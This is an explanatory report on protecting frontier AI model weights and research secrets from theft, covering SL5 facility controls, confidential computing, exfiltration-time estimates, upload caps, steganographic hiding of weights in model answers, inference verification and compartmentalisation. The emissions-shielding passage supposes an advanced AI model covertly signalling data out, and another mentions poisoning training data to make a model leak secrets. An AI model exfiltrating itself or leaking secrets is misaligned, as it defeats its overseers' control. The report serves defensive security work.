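Thiergart and colleagues start with measures that take years to arrange and deliberately leave most of a security team's daily work to later versions. Builders put radio shielding into a facility's walls during construction. Chip designers must include security features before the design goes to the factory, so a laboratory that waits until the chips are on sale has no influence over those features. A company also needs time to set up a vetting programme and put its staff through it. The selection is based on lead time, so a control that is left out may matter just as much as one that is included.

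NIST is preparing its own overlays for AI systems and published a concept paper in August 2025, but these overlays are meant for much more ordinary organisations. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that the user already meets the catalogue's moderate baseline, which is for systems whose failure would do serious but not catastrophic harm. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build instead on the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold classified information. A laboratory could follow NIST's overlay faithfully and still be far from SL5.

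The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world, though it may link several offices and data centres over encrypted lines. The network contains Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks that each occupy a single building and hold the weights of the most sensitive models. Work that needs the weights, such as training and running the models, happens there on machines that run only approved code. Hardware limits how fast data can leave. Most research happens outside the enclaves, where staff and AI models can test new code on confined machines.

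### Following three threats to their requirements

Encrypted lines between buildings are an obvious target for a state, which can tap them and may know of a flaw in the encryption equipment. As the Crypto AG case shows, it may even own the manufacturer. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require at least two encryption devices in series on each line, from different manufacturers, so that an attacker has to defeat every device. Encrypted traffic from a Weight Enclave must also run through hardened, alarmed conduit when it leaves the protected area. One of their main open questions is still whether any long-distance connection can be safe from a state, however many encryption devices it has.

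A state may also try to read the faint radio signals that computers emit. Thiergart and colleagues add a newer worry that an advanced AI model might vary these signals on purpose to send messages out. They require a shielded enclosure around the racks in each Weight Enclave that weakens signals by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their original power, across frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. The walls of the protected area have their own shielding, and separate equipment smooths the power supply so that its fluctuations reveal nothing. Whether the racks need the full 100 decibels is another open question.

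The hardest threat to write a requirement for is an employee who works for a foreign state. A government can investigate a person's life in ways that a private employer can't. The draft has staff fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the questionnaire for American security clearances, which the company checks against sources it can legally use. The company also interviews staff at the two highest sensitivity levels and their referees, and it rescreens staff at the highest level every 13 months. Thiergart and colleagues think this is the best a private company can do, but doubt that it is good enough.

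So they add controls that assume the vetting will sometimes fail. Operations on the weights require two people, including at least one custodian with the highest clearance, and the company can split a cryptographic key so neither person can act alone. Only custodians may enter the protected area without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A state then needs two agents in the right jobs on the same shift, or one agent and a way to deceive the other person. That is much harder than recruiting one agent, though an intelligence service that can spend years on a single target might still manage it.

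### Protecting the weights while a chip is using them

A company can encrypt weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to use them unencrypted. On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can read them while the chip is using them. Confidential computing prevents this by giving the chip a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which the rest of the machine cannot read.

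The owner of the weights needs a way to verify that the sealed area is genuine. The manufacturer embeds a unique secret key in each chip. Each time the chip starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with its key. This is called attestation. The owner checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it has approved. If they match, the owner releases the weights, encrypted so that only this chip can read them. The chip decrypts them inside the sealed area, runs the model and sends out only the answer.

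RAND sets three conditions for confidential computing. The sealed area must withstand physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must never leave that area, and the area must run only audited code that cannot output the weights. RAND's experts disagreed on much else but overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step. In mid-2024 they did not think it was ready for everyday use on AI chips, and the physical protection was missing altogether.

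Some of these gaps remain. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a trusted environment in the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code. Commercial manufacturers still exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted secret keys from the trusted environments of Intel and AMD processors. They needed physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment, and showed that the stolen keys also undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips. Confidential computing with current chips can therefore protect the weights from a hacker in the operating system, but a laboratory still has to keep intruders and dishonest technicians away from the hardware.

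A subtler problem is that an attacker who controls the server might run a series of approved operations that are each harmless but together leak the weights. The chip's firmware could prevent this by checking that operations run in an approved order. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, does this and also removes the need to trust the main processor. Alternatively, the laboratory could combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak anything, alone or together. This would not need the chip maker's help, but it would make the laboratory's software more complicated.

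The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted for their July 2026 agenda ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among the field's priorities. They ranked a more ambitious idea eighth, a "tamper-proof secure weight module", which is specialised hardware that protects weights against theft and misuse. RAND had already described a device of this kind for SL5. It would be a version of the hardware security module, a sealed box that organisations use to hold cryptographic keys. Once the weights were loaded, the box would run or fine-tune the model within strict limits, but its hardware would have no command for getting the weights out.

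RAND expects such a device to be far more robust than its other proposals, because even a group of insiders working together couldn't take the weights. It notes that the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites protect their most important keys in a similar way. The comparison is limited because such a key is tiny and is used for one small calculation, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes and have to be spread over many chips that constantly exchange data. RAND did not know of any working example and left several design problems open, such as how the chips would synchronise their weights during training. The device also wouldn't prevent distillation, since a rival could still collect the model's answers.

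These works all favor secure hardware, but they are not fully independent of one another, because the field is small and they share contributors. Sella Nevo and Dan Lahav co-wrote both RAND's 2024 study and the 2026 agenda. Gekker, Omer Nevo and Vijay Bolina co-wrote the agenda and also contributed to the SL5 standard.

### The cost in speed and access

RAND's experts argued most about measures that would slow down research or change how people work together. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought that such a cut was unnecessary, or that no laboratory could work that way. RAND's caps of 100, 50 and 20 people are a compromise, and it hopes that better interfaces will let more people do useful work without being able to copy the weights.

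Researchers would quickly notice the added security. Many of the tools they use to debug models or study their inner workings give full access to the weights, which would break RAND's rules at SL3. At SL4, popular machine learning platforms would probably fail a security review because they depend on so much outside code. The company would have to secure them at great expense or write its own. At SL5, staff may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a model that has stopped working.

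Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding inside the Weight Enclaves. Researchers used to changing a line of code and seeing the result a minute later would first have to submit the new code for testing and signing. The protected areas would have no windows, phones or video calls. Training one model across several sites may become impossible, because somebody would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks. The draft tentatively suggests that sites might exchange their updates this way once a day.

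Keeping most research outside the enclaves should reduce these burdens, but how much depends on how often people need the weights. Someone testing an idea on a small model may hardly notice the enclaves, while someone studying the internal workings of the best model would work in one all day.

A company also can't get everything on the list, even with enough money and time. The US government reserves its strongest encryption devices for itself and its contractors, and only companies with a government contract can use its programme of trusted chip factories. It also controls the security clearance system, which private vetting can only imitate. Inspecting buildings is a problem too, because under the draft the company's own security chief certifies that its facilities meet the standard. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether that provides any real assurance.

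### Is SL5 achievable?

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible", and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. This is less pessimistic than it sounds, because RAND left out measures that would need novel research or might prove infeasible, and most of what remains is difficult engineering, construction and management. The SL5 Task Force largely agrees and has given a date for reaching SL5.

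Some of RAND's experts doubted that any system could seriously obstruct an OC5 operation, and past breaches support them. RAND's list of organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches includes several American intelligence agencies and Iran's nuclear programme. The agencies had cleared staff, guarded buildings and access to the help that AI companies are now told to ask for. Since they still could not keep their secrets, there is little reason to expect a young company that hires quickly and publishes much of its research to do better.

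One answer is that weights are easier to keep secret than intelligence reports. An agency has to show its reports to many people, and any of them can remember or photograph a page. Nobody needs to see the weights, and the file is far too large to memorise. The sceptics can reply that a report can be locked in a safe when nobody is using it, while the weights of a working model sit unencrypted in the memory of many chips all day.

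How well the weights can be protected depends largely on who is using the model. RAND thinks nobody can defend an internet-connected system against a determined state with off-the-shelf products and standard practice. Thiergart and colleagues avoid this problem by having no connection, but their design is for a laboratory that uses its best model internally. It does not cover selling that model to millions of customers with the same protection. For public services, RAND proposes the sealed device, which is still on a research agenda. One could therefore be fairly optimistic about protecting an unreleased model by the end of the decade and still agree with the sceptics about models on sale.

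It will also be difficult to know whether a company's defences can stop a state. The company can hire a team to attack its own systems, and RAND wants that team to have experience of foreign intelligence services. But no such team will have the resources of an OC5 operation, so the first full test of the defences would be a real attack, which the company might never notice.

A laboratory that plans to switch on SL5 within six months may still do so too late. A state willing to mount an OC5 operation may have started years earlier, and its agent could be among the trusted staff who move to the new network. Any model trained before the switch will also have spent time on less secure machines. Switching is therefore most useful before the laboratory has a model that needs the protection, but that is also when the loss of speed will be hardest to justify.

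## How long would it take to copy the weights out?

An intruder who has reached the weights still has to get them out of the building. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* notes that weights can leave physically, for instance on a hard drive, or through the data centre's internet connection. Most research concerns the internet connection, because the owner can measure and limit the data sent over it.

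### Size divided by rate

The time needed to copy the weights out is the file size divided by the outgoing data rate the thief can use. The file size is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up, divided by whatever compression ratio the thief can achieve.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte. Sending it would take about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second, or about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second. Compressing the file tenfold first would cut the 116 days to about 12.

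The rate is the hardest of these numbers to know because it depends on how much a thief can send unnoticed. Suppose a very large chat service sends its customers a terabyte of text a day, or nearly 12 megabytes a second on average. A thief sending 10 megabytes a second would nearly double the outgoing traffic, while one sending 100 kilobytes a second would add less than 1 per cent.

### Limits on outgoing data

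A laboratory can slow the copying by capping how much data may leave its servers. In May 2025, Anthropic described controls of this kind, which block suspicious traffic when an unusual amount of data is going out. The company expected the caps eventually to be low enough that even a thief who controlled much of its system would find it very difficult to finish before being detected. Anthropic's report presents these controls as protection against attackers other than states.

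An upload cap has to leave room for the model's answers to customers. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Ryan Greenblatt's 2024 essay for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, compares everything a model would write in its lifetime with the size of its weights. If the writing takes up less space, even a thief who controlled every outgoing bit could not get the whole file out. Greenblatt imagines a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book for each of 8 billion people. At a tenth of a bit per token, the books total only 10 terabytes.

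Getting down to a tenth of a bit per token takes heavy compression. Greenblatt would put a weaker model, one whose theft the laboratory could tolerate, on both sides of the boundary. The weaker model can often predict what the stronger one will write, so the protected side needs to send only the corrections. In tests on small models, his colleague Fabien Roger got below one bit per token, but a tenth looked unlikely without further measures. At one bit per token, the books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights. Greenblatt, who says he is not a security expert, gave the scheme a 25 per cent chance of cheaply ensuring that nobody could take the weights without a physical break-in, and a 60 per cent chance of at least being a useful line of defence.

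Text compression has since improved, though the strongest methods change the reply the customer gets. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, shrank chatbot replies to about a tenth of their size without losing a word. They shrank solutions to competition maths problems to about 4 per cent of their original size by first having the model rewrite them more briefly. In their most extreme scheme, a small model drafts an answer and sends the large one ten yes-or-no questions about it, so only ten bits leave the protected servers.

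On school maths problems that the small model had got wrong and the large one could solve, the small model reached a correct solution 23 per cent of the time with the large model's ten answers, and 19 per cent of the time when it answered its own questions. In these tests, the large model was given the correct solution. A customer would get something much closer to the small model than to the one the laboratory is protecting.

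### How far a thief could shrink the file

Compression also helps the thief. A company needs a compressed model to run quickly, but a thief can accept an unusable file and repair it later with further training. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference this makes on two small open-weight models. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After repair, it scored 54.9 per cent on a standard knowledge test, compared with 56.5 per cent for the original. The repair used about 0.01 per cent as much text as the original training.

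The larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did much worse. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent on a test where guessing gets about 25. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because it had only a twentieth as much retraining as the smaller one. Brown and colleagues suspect that large models compress better than small ones, because the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model stayed close to the originals even after a 160-fold reduction. They did not fully test how well that model still worked.

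Their claim that thieves could compress models 16-fold to 100-fold with little loss of quality therefore rests mainly on a model hundreds of times smaller than a frontier model. In the one-terabyte example, each parameter takes up eight bits, so tenfold compression leaves 0.8 bits, which is less than the 1.15 bits at which the small model stayed nearly intact. The thief can finish in 12 days with a good copy only if large models compress better than the small one did.

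Brown and colleagues also estimated how long it would take to steal a model like GPT-4. Their thief has already broken into a server that answers customers. Because the company inspects outgoing traffic, he has to hide the weights inside normal-looking answers to accounts he controls. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each user receives per day, N is the number of accounts, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. They set M at 28.8 trillion bits and c at 1/32, with N no higher than 200,000 and s no higher than a tenth. The table applies the formula at those upper limits, so it gives the thief's best times.

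| What each user receives per day | Hidden data sent per day | Time without compression | Time with 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 0.6 gigabytes | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 31 gigabytes | 118 days | 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of audio | 607 gigabytes | 6 days | 4 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | 23 terabytes | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

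The kind of output matters even more than the compression, because a picture or a recording can hold far more hidden data than a page of text. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from the ones that send finished images and sound to customers, which would put the thief in roughly the situation shown in the first row.

They assume the company has a 0.1 per cent chance of noticing the theft on any given day. In the text-only case, the thief would then have a 0.2 per cent chance of finishing undetected without compression and an 83 per cent chance with it. The assumption probably favours the thief, because it keeps the daily chance of detection the same however much he sends, and 200,000 fake customers would be hard to hide.

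The researchers tried three defences that need few resources, but none would stop a determined thief. Training the model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress. Regularly rearranging the weights stops pieces copied at different times from fitting together, without changing the model's answers. The researchers could undo the rearrangement for a single layer with little computing, though recovering a whole model was much harder.

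The researchers had the most success with a hidden mark in the weights that records where and when the company made each copy. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. The mark could help the owner trace a stolen model that turned up in public, but not one that an intelligence service ran in private, because the owner would have no copy to examine.

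### Checking the answers for hidden data

A company can also check whether the answers it sends out are the ones its model would have given. A language model chooses its words using random numbers, which the computer generates from a starting value called a seed. With the same model, question and seed, a second computer should produce almost the same answer. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, found that tiny rounding differences left the next token in doubt only about 2 per cent of the time. A thief who wants to escape notice has to hide the stolen data in those uncertain tokens.

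In this scheme, the company logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate server re-checks a random sample. Tests covered four open-weight models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from real conversations. On the largest model, a thief could use less than 0.5 per cent of the answers' capacity without arousing suspicion. For a 1-terabyte model on a service that sends out a terabyte a day, that lengthens the theft from about one day to more than 200. The one-day figure is for a thief who replaces every answer on the service with stolen data, which customers would notice long before the day was over. A thief trying to avoid notice would take longer than that even without the checks.

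Checking an answer takes less compute than writing it, because the server reads the finished text in one pass instead of producing it token by token. This typically uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently. The server also needs to check only a sample of answers. If a service sent 500 million answers a day and 1 per cent of them carried stolen data, checking one in 5,000 would turn up about 1,000 of those each day.

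The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the paper gives it as below 1 per cent in the abstract and as 0.01 per cent in the list of contributions. If the rate applies to single tokens, as the tests suggest, a legitimate answer of 500 tokens would set off about five false alarms at 1 per cent, while at 0.01 per cent about one such answer in 20 would set off an alarm. The security team would still have to decide how many suspicious tokens from one user or machine justify an investigation.

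The method also works only if the thief cannot tamper with the logs, predict which answers the company will check, or get into the checking server. A thief who controls the machines that answer customers may well be able to reach these systems too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping the checking server almost entirely disconnected from the rest of the company's network.

### Routes around the internet connection

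A cap on internet traffic doesn't stop an insider from copying the weights onto a storage device. A portable drive that records a gigabyte a second could copy the one-terabyte file in about 17 minutes, though guards can search people on the way out. Brown and colleagues leave out this kind of theft. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt accepts that it remains possible, but thinks forcing thieves to come in person would be a big improvement.

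A thief might also read the memory of the AI chips from outside the machine that controls them, for example by attaching a device to the wiring or using another computer in a shared data centre. Standard software stores the weights in long unbroken stretches and in a predictable order, so a raw copy of the memory is fairly easy to reassemble. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes a program that scatters the weights around the memory and fills the link between chip and main processor with dummy traffic.

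Without CloakLM, researchers reassembled up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a raw copy in about eight hours. With it, they could not reassemble even 64 megabytes in that time. CloakLM's dummy traffic slowed the copying of 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. At that rate, about 100 megabytes a second, a thief could still copy a terabyte in roughly three hours, so the protection has to come mainly from the scrambling. An eight-hour test is weak evidence that the scrambling would stop a state, which could work on the stolen copy for months.

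In tests on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, CloakLM did not measurably slow a running model unless it reshuffled the memory very often. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte. Jain and colleagues only emulated the attack on the wiring, because the real attack needs custom hardware.

They also assume that the thief has not broken into the machine running the model, since the software there keeps track of where every piece is. The other two studies assume such a break-in, so a laboratory worried about both kinds of attack would need both kinds of defence. Jain and colleagues intend CloakLM to complement confidential computing, which on Nvidia's chips controls access to the memory without encrypting its contents.

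### Many servers, small models and partial copies

A cap on upload speed that looks safe for one server may be far too high if it is applied separately to every server in a data centre. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of a thief who controls 10,000 servers and has each one send a different ten-thousandth of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, each share is 100 megabytes. At 100 kilobytes a second per server, the whole theft takes about 17 minutes, too fast for anyone to step in, whereas one server would need 116 days. The cap therefore has to apply to the combined rate of all data leaving the site.

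Smaller models get much less protection from their size. A model with 30 billion parameters at one byte each would take three and a half days to send at 100 kilobytes a second. Greenblatt noted that companies also tend to generate far more text per byte of weights with their cheaper models. They would therefore have to set the cap higher for the models that are quickest to steal.

The calculation also counts a theft as successful only once the whole model has been copied out. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, but they did not test this. Their own results give some reason to doubt it. If a thief can discard more than 90 per cent of the information in a model and retrain the rest into something that works, he may be able to do the same with a file that has gaps. Even an incomplete copy could reveal some of the know-how behind the model.

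## How long can the know-how behind a model stay secret?

A model's weights are so large that the owner has some time to notice a theft while they are being copied. Algorithmic insights can be stolen much faster, because the useful part of a new training method may fit on a page. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, compares stealing 2 terabytes of weights with stealing 1 kilobyte of recent research secrets. It describes the difference as about a million times, but the two figures differ by a factor of 2 billion. At 100 kilobytes a second, a one-terabyte model takes 116 days to copy, and a kilobyte takes a hundredth of a second.

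### Where one training recipe resides

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional company, FrontierOrg. Its engineers have found a training recipe, a combination of techniques and settings that produces a model of a given quality with much less computing than competitors need. The saving is worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief can copy the recipe's code, steal a document that describes it, or get one of its developers to reveal it.

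In the example, Dr Chen, a researcher on another team, asks how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data. FrontierOrg has no rules about who may see what, so a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. Dr Chen downloads it to her laptop. An intruder now needs access only to that laptop or one of those employees' accounts to steal the recipe, and the company cannot tell how many copies exist.

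Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how complicated it is, so a company can't count on its most valuable ideas being hard to steal. A custom training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorise, but the central idea of the transformer is short enough to let slip in casual conversation.

### Why people are the weak point

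RAND consulted 20 experts for the study. Ten met in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed remotely. RAND also held eight individual interviews. The experts judged, yes or no, whether each grade of attacker could use each method and whether defences would work. RAND converted the totals to a five-point scale and compared the attackers' scores with the defences' to see where its draft security levels were too weak or too strong.

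Of the 44 attack vectors, 38 come from RAND's earlier work on weights. Five of the six new ones involve watching people or getting them to talk: learning secrets from former employees, drawing secrets out in conversation, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, and looking over somebody's shoulder. The sixth is tampering with a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to a place the thief can reach.

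The experts rated human intelligence, and exploiting weaknesses in the defender's staff and procedures, as highly feasible for every grade of attacker. RAND's 2024 study, by contrast, gave amateurs the lowest possible score for every human intelligence method against weights. The new list includes easier methods, and the target is now insights, which an employee can give away just by talking.

A researcher may give away secrets without knowing it. Intelligence officers use a technique called elicitation, in which they steer an apparently innocent conversation towards the information they want. AI researchers are used to discussing their work, and may well answer a good technical question over a conference dinner. People who change jobs pose a similar problem. The Google engineer Linwei Ding copied files, but a former employee can pass on a technique from memory without realising that the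 old employer considers it secret.

Secrets can also leak through screens and AI coding assistants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which testers visited 46 companies in eight countries and tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91 per cent of attempts, about half of them within 15 minutes. Coding assistants are a newer danger, because one that can read all of a company's code may suggest a secret technique to a programmer who has no permission to see it.

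The ratings are hard to check because the study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix contains the FrontierOrg example instead. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in AI research, while three specialised in human intelligence attacks. The panel was therefore better placed to judge how a spy would approach a researcher than how much security a researcher could tolerate.

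### Following the recipe up the scale

A company can lock its weights in a few places, but its researchers need the insights to do their jobs. RAND's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that each person sees only what they need for their work. This limits how much a single spy or stolen account can reveal. Experts of all backgrounds agreed that it is needed to protect insights, and the five insight security levels differ mostly in how strictly the company enforces it.

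ISL1 adds very little to ordinary office security. The company keeps its internal test models off the public internet and runs software that detects intruders. Every employee, including Dr Chen, can still open the full recipe in an internal repository, so a thief needs only one stolen login to copy it.

At ISL2, staff share sensitive research only with the teams that need it, though this depends more on managers' judgement than on technical barriers. The company also forbids sending insights over insecure channels and has a set procedure for departing staff. When Dr Chen's manager asks, the leader of the recipe team sends a summary of how the recipe responds to different data, so an intruder in Dr Chen's account would find the summary but not the recipe.

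ISL3 turns the custom into formal compartments, each with a codeword, a list of members and its own confidentiality agreement. The company labels documents by sensitivity, monitors staff for unusual behaviour, and bans personal devices and removable storage from AI research. A member of the recipe's compartment, ALPINE, now writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it to Dr Chen's compartment, SUMMIT, over a channel that logs the transfer. The system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. An insider who asked several compartments for material would leave a visible trail.

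At ISL4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an intruder who controls every SUMMIT server still can't read ALPINE's files. Two people in ALPINE must approve the summary, which carries a hidden mark identifying its recipient. The company also plants false information to see where it turns up. Staff must now also report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and work remotely only from approved addresses.

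At ISL5 the two teams work in separate shielded buildings, and Dr Chen doesn't know who belongs to ALPINE. She sends her request through an administrator who has no access to the technical content. Two ALPINE researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and two people hand it over on a removable drive. Nobody works on insights from home, and the company may require staff to live on site. It also limits access to people cleared by a single government.

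By this point a state has to recruit someone inside ALPINE, and someone it recruits in SUMMIT is of little use. Encryption and hidden marks protect documents, but the researchers in ALPINE know the recipe and will still remember it if they resign.

### Quist's formula for how secrets leak

Governments have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI companies have. Arvin Quist, a former research scientist who wrote on how the US government classifies technical information, tried in the early 1990s to put it into an equation. *Classification Duration Based on the Probability of Unauthorized Disclosure*, an appendix to his book on classification, estimates the chance that a secret reaches an adversary as

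P = k × N × C × R × D × U × A

where

- k is the chance that one communication contains the secret by mistake
- N is the number of people who know the secret
- C is the average number of communications each of them sends in a year
- R is the chance that a reviewer overlooks the mistake
- D is the average number of copies of each communication
- U is the chance that an unauthorised person receives it
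- A is the chance that this person passes it to the adversary.

Suppose 100 people know a secret and each writes 50 documents a year for outsiders. Quist guesses that one such document in 10,000 contains a secret by mistake, which makes one mistake every two years. If each document goes to 20 people, and one recipient in 1,000 passes the secret to a foreign government, the annual chance of a leak is 1 per cent. A reviewer who catches 99 mistakes out of 100 reduces that chance to 0.01 per cent.

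A spy needs to send only one copy of one message and won't submit it for review, so for spying Quist sets every factor in the equation to 1 except k and N, the number of people. Here k is the chance that a given person is a spy, which Quist puts at about one in 100,000, based on publicly reported cases among Americans with security clearances. With the other factors set to 1, ten times as many people means ten times the risk.

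The risk from overheard talk grows differently because it takes two people who both know the secret. They might discuss their project in a canteen or an airport lounge and let something slip where a stranger can hear it. If N people know the secret, there are N × (N − 1) / 2 possible pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 people and 499,500 for 1,000. The risk therefore rises roughly with the square of the number who know. Quist multiplies the number of pairs by another constant, since most possible conversations never take place.

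This gives a second argument for compartmentalisation. If a project splits its 1,000 people into ten isolated groups of 100, the number of possible pairs falls from 499,500 to 49,500. General Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, had divided his staff for a different reason, to limit what any one spy could learn. Splitting a project reduces both what each spy can reveal and the number of careless conversations, though it doesn't change the expected number of spies.

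The equation gives an expected number of leaks, which approximates a probability only when the number is small. For a large enough group, P would exceed 1. Quist also counts communications by the year but takes his spying rate from "recent decades", so the two risks aren't strictly comparable.

The square rule also fails for very large groups, since nobody in a project of 10,000 people talks to all the others. It makes more sense to cap the number of colleagues each person talks to, so that the risk for large projects rises roughly in proportion to their size. Quist instead suggests capping N at about 100 in the formula for overheard talk. Taken literally, that would mean a project of 10,000 people leaks no more this way than one of 100.

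The constants are the biggest problem. Quist says they may be wrong by a factor of ten, and the ranges in his summary, *Table G.1*, are far wider than that. At the top of the range, where foreign agents target the places where staff socialise, one careless conversation per person adds as much risk as the possibility that the person is a spy. At the bottom, where a spy would overhear only by chance, it would take 10 million conversations per person to add that much risk. His belief that talk is a major source of leaks therefore depends on the assumption that somebody is trying to listen, which is probably fair for a laboratory that a state has targeted.

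Wide access also makes a leaker less likely to be caught, an effect the equation does not include. Quist reports that when the US Justice Department receives a request to investigate a leak, it often asks first how many people had access. If the answer is several hundred, it will probably not investigate.

### The chance of at least one spy

Dean assumes a much higher rate of spying than Quist does. He starts by assuming that 0.5 per cent of an American laboratory's privileged staff are actively leaking to the other side, either as spies or under coercion. Privileged staff are those with authorised access to more than a tenth of the most useful secrets of the past 30 days.

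If each of N staff members independently has a probability r of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − (1 − r)^N. For 200 people at 0.5 per cent each, this is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 per cent, whereas Quist's method of multiplying N by r would give 100 per cent. For 50 people, the chance is 22 per cent.

| Share of staff compromised | 50 people | 200 people | 1,000 people |
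|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (Quist's rate for cleared Americans) | 0.05% | 0.2% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.5% (Dean's starting assumption) | 22% | 63% | 99% |
| 1% (Dean's peak, for 2026) | 39% | 87% | More than 99.9% |

Dean offers little support for the 0.5 per cent. He calls it roughly consistent with the share of Soviet spies among the 1,000 most important people on the atomic bomb project, which would imply about five spies, but he gives no names or count. He also polled people at AI security workshops and found some support for the idea that a group of 200 closely watched employees might include a spy, but a poll of opinions doesn't measure how many spies there are.

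Quist's rate is 500 times lower, but probably much too low for this purpose. It covers everyone with a clearance, most of whom know nothing that a foreign state would work hard to get, and it counts only the spies whose cases became public. The true rate for a leading laboratory could be almost anywhere between the two rates, or above both.

The formula also makes small groups look safer than they are, because it holds the rate constant. A state that wants one source will try harder with each person when there are only 50 to choose from. Giving fewer people access should still help, since the company can vet 50 people more thoroughly than 1,000, but it may reduce the risk by less than the table suggests.

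### One year or many?

The main text of Quist's book, *Security Classification of Information*, collects several opinions on how long secrets last, which none of these estimates measures directly. In 1970 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years, and that it was more reasonable to expect others to have it in as little as one year. Hanson Baldwin, a military journalist, likewise thought no military secret could be kept for long.

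Vannevar Bush, who directed American military research in the Second World War, wrote that this view "flies in the face of the facts". His example was the use of pulses to detect submarines. The United States had worked on this for years and kept it secret, which Bush thought was very fortunate for the country in the war.

The task force and Bush were partly talking about different things. The task force was describing classified information in general, and its one-year figure allowed for independent discovery as well as spying. Bush showed that a particular secret could last much longer, but not how often that happens. Quist quotes no count of secrets kept and lost from either of them. John Foster, a former Pentagon research director, said in 1974 that no formula could give the number of years, because too much depended on technology, politics and the success of each side's spies.

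Secrets may have become harder to keep since then. Just Security's *The Declining Half-Life of Secrets* argued in 2015 that intelligence operations that might once have stayed hidden for 25 years or more now come to light much sooner, partly because the internet lets anyone publish a leak without persuading a newspaper. Another reason it gives is the attitude of technical staff. The essay's author, who had helped review American surveillance, met nobody in the intelligence agencies who considered Edward Snowden a whistleblower, but a leader at a large Silicon Valley company told him that more than 90 per cent of its employees would.

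That argument concerns secrets that somebody wants the public to know, and few people will feel a moral duty to reveal a training recipe. But AI companies hire from the same profession, and a researcher who thinks science should be open, or that no single company should control AI, might feel justified in sharing a recipe.

An AI insight may also lose its value before anyone steals it. Better methods have tended to halve the computing a model needs about every eight months. A rival who never learned of a technique that halves training computation could therefore expect to make up the saving with other methods in roughly that time, though the owner would have made further progress too. The task force's one year would be long enough for many insights, but a technique that many later ones depend on would need protection for longer.

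### What compartments cost

The experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential for defending against a state. On measures that slow research down, both sides largely accepted that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive, but they disagreed about whether the secrets were worth the expense.

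Choices about data, model design and training affect one another, so researchers constantly need to know what other teams have found. At ISL5, answering Dr Chen's question would take at least six other people, and she couldn't check whether the summary had left out the detail that mattered to her, so she would probably ask fewer questions. Other teams might repeat experiments that had already failed elsewhere in the company, because the failures would be secret too.

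Secrecy that slows a company's own research also reduces the lead it is meant to protect. If secrecy slowed a laboratory's research by a quarter, to use an invented figure, the laboratory would lose six months of progress over two years, so the secrecy would be worthwhile only if it set the rival back by more than that. This may be the case if the rival has plenty of chips and engineers and mainly lacks ideas. It is much less likely if the rival is close behind and making similar discoveries independently.

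The strictest rules could cause leaks. Some researchers will not want to live on site, and foreign staff may be unable to get a clearance. Those who leave take what they know to their next employer. Many insights may also lose their value before a company can set up secure buildings and vetting programmes. The company therefore has to decide on ISL5 before it knows which discoveries it will protect.

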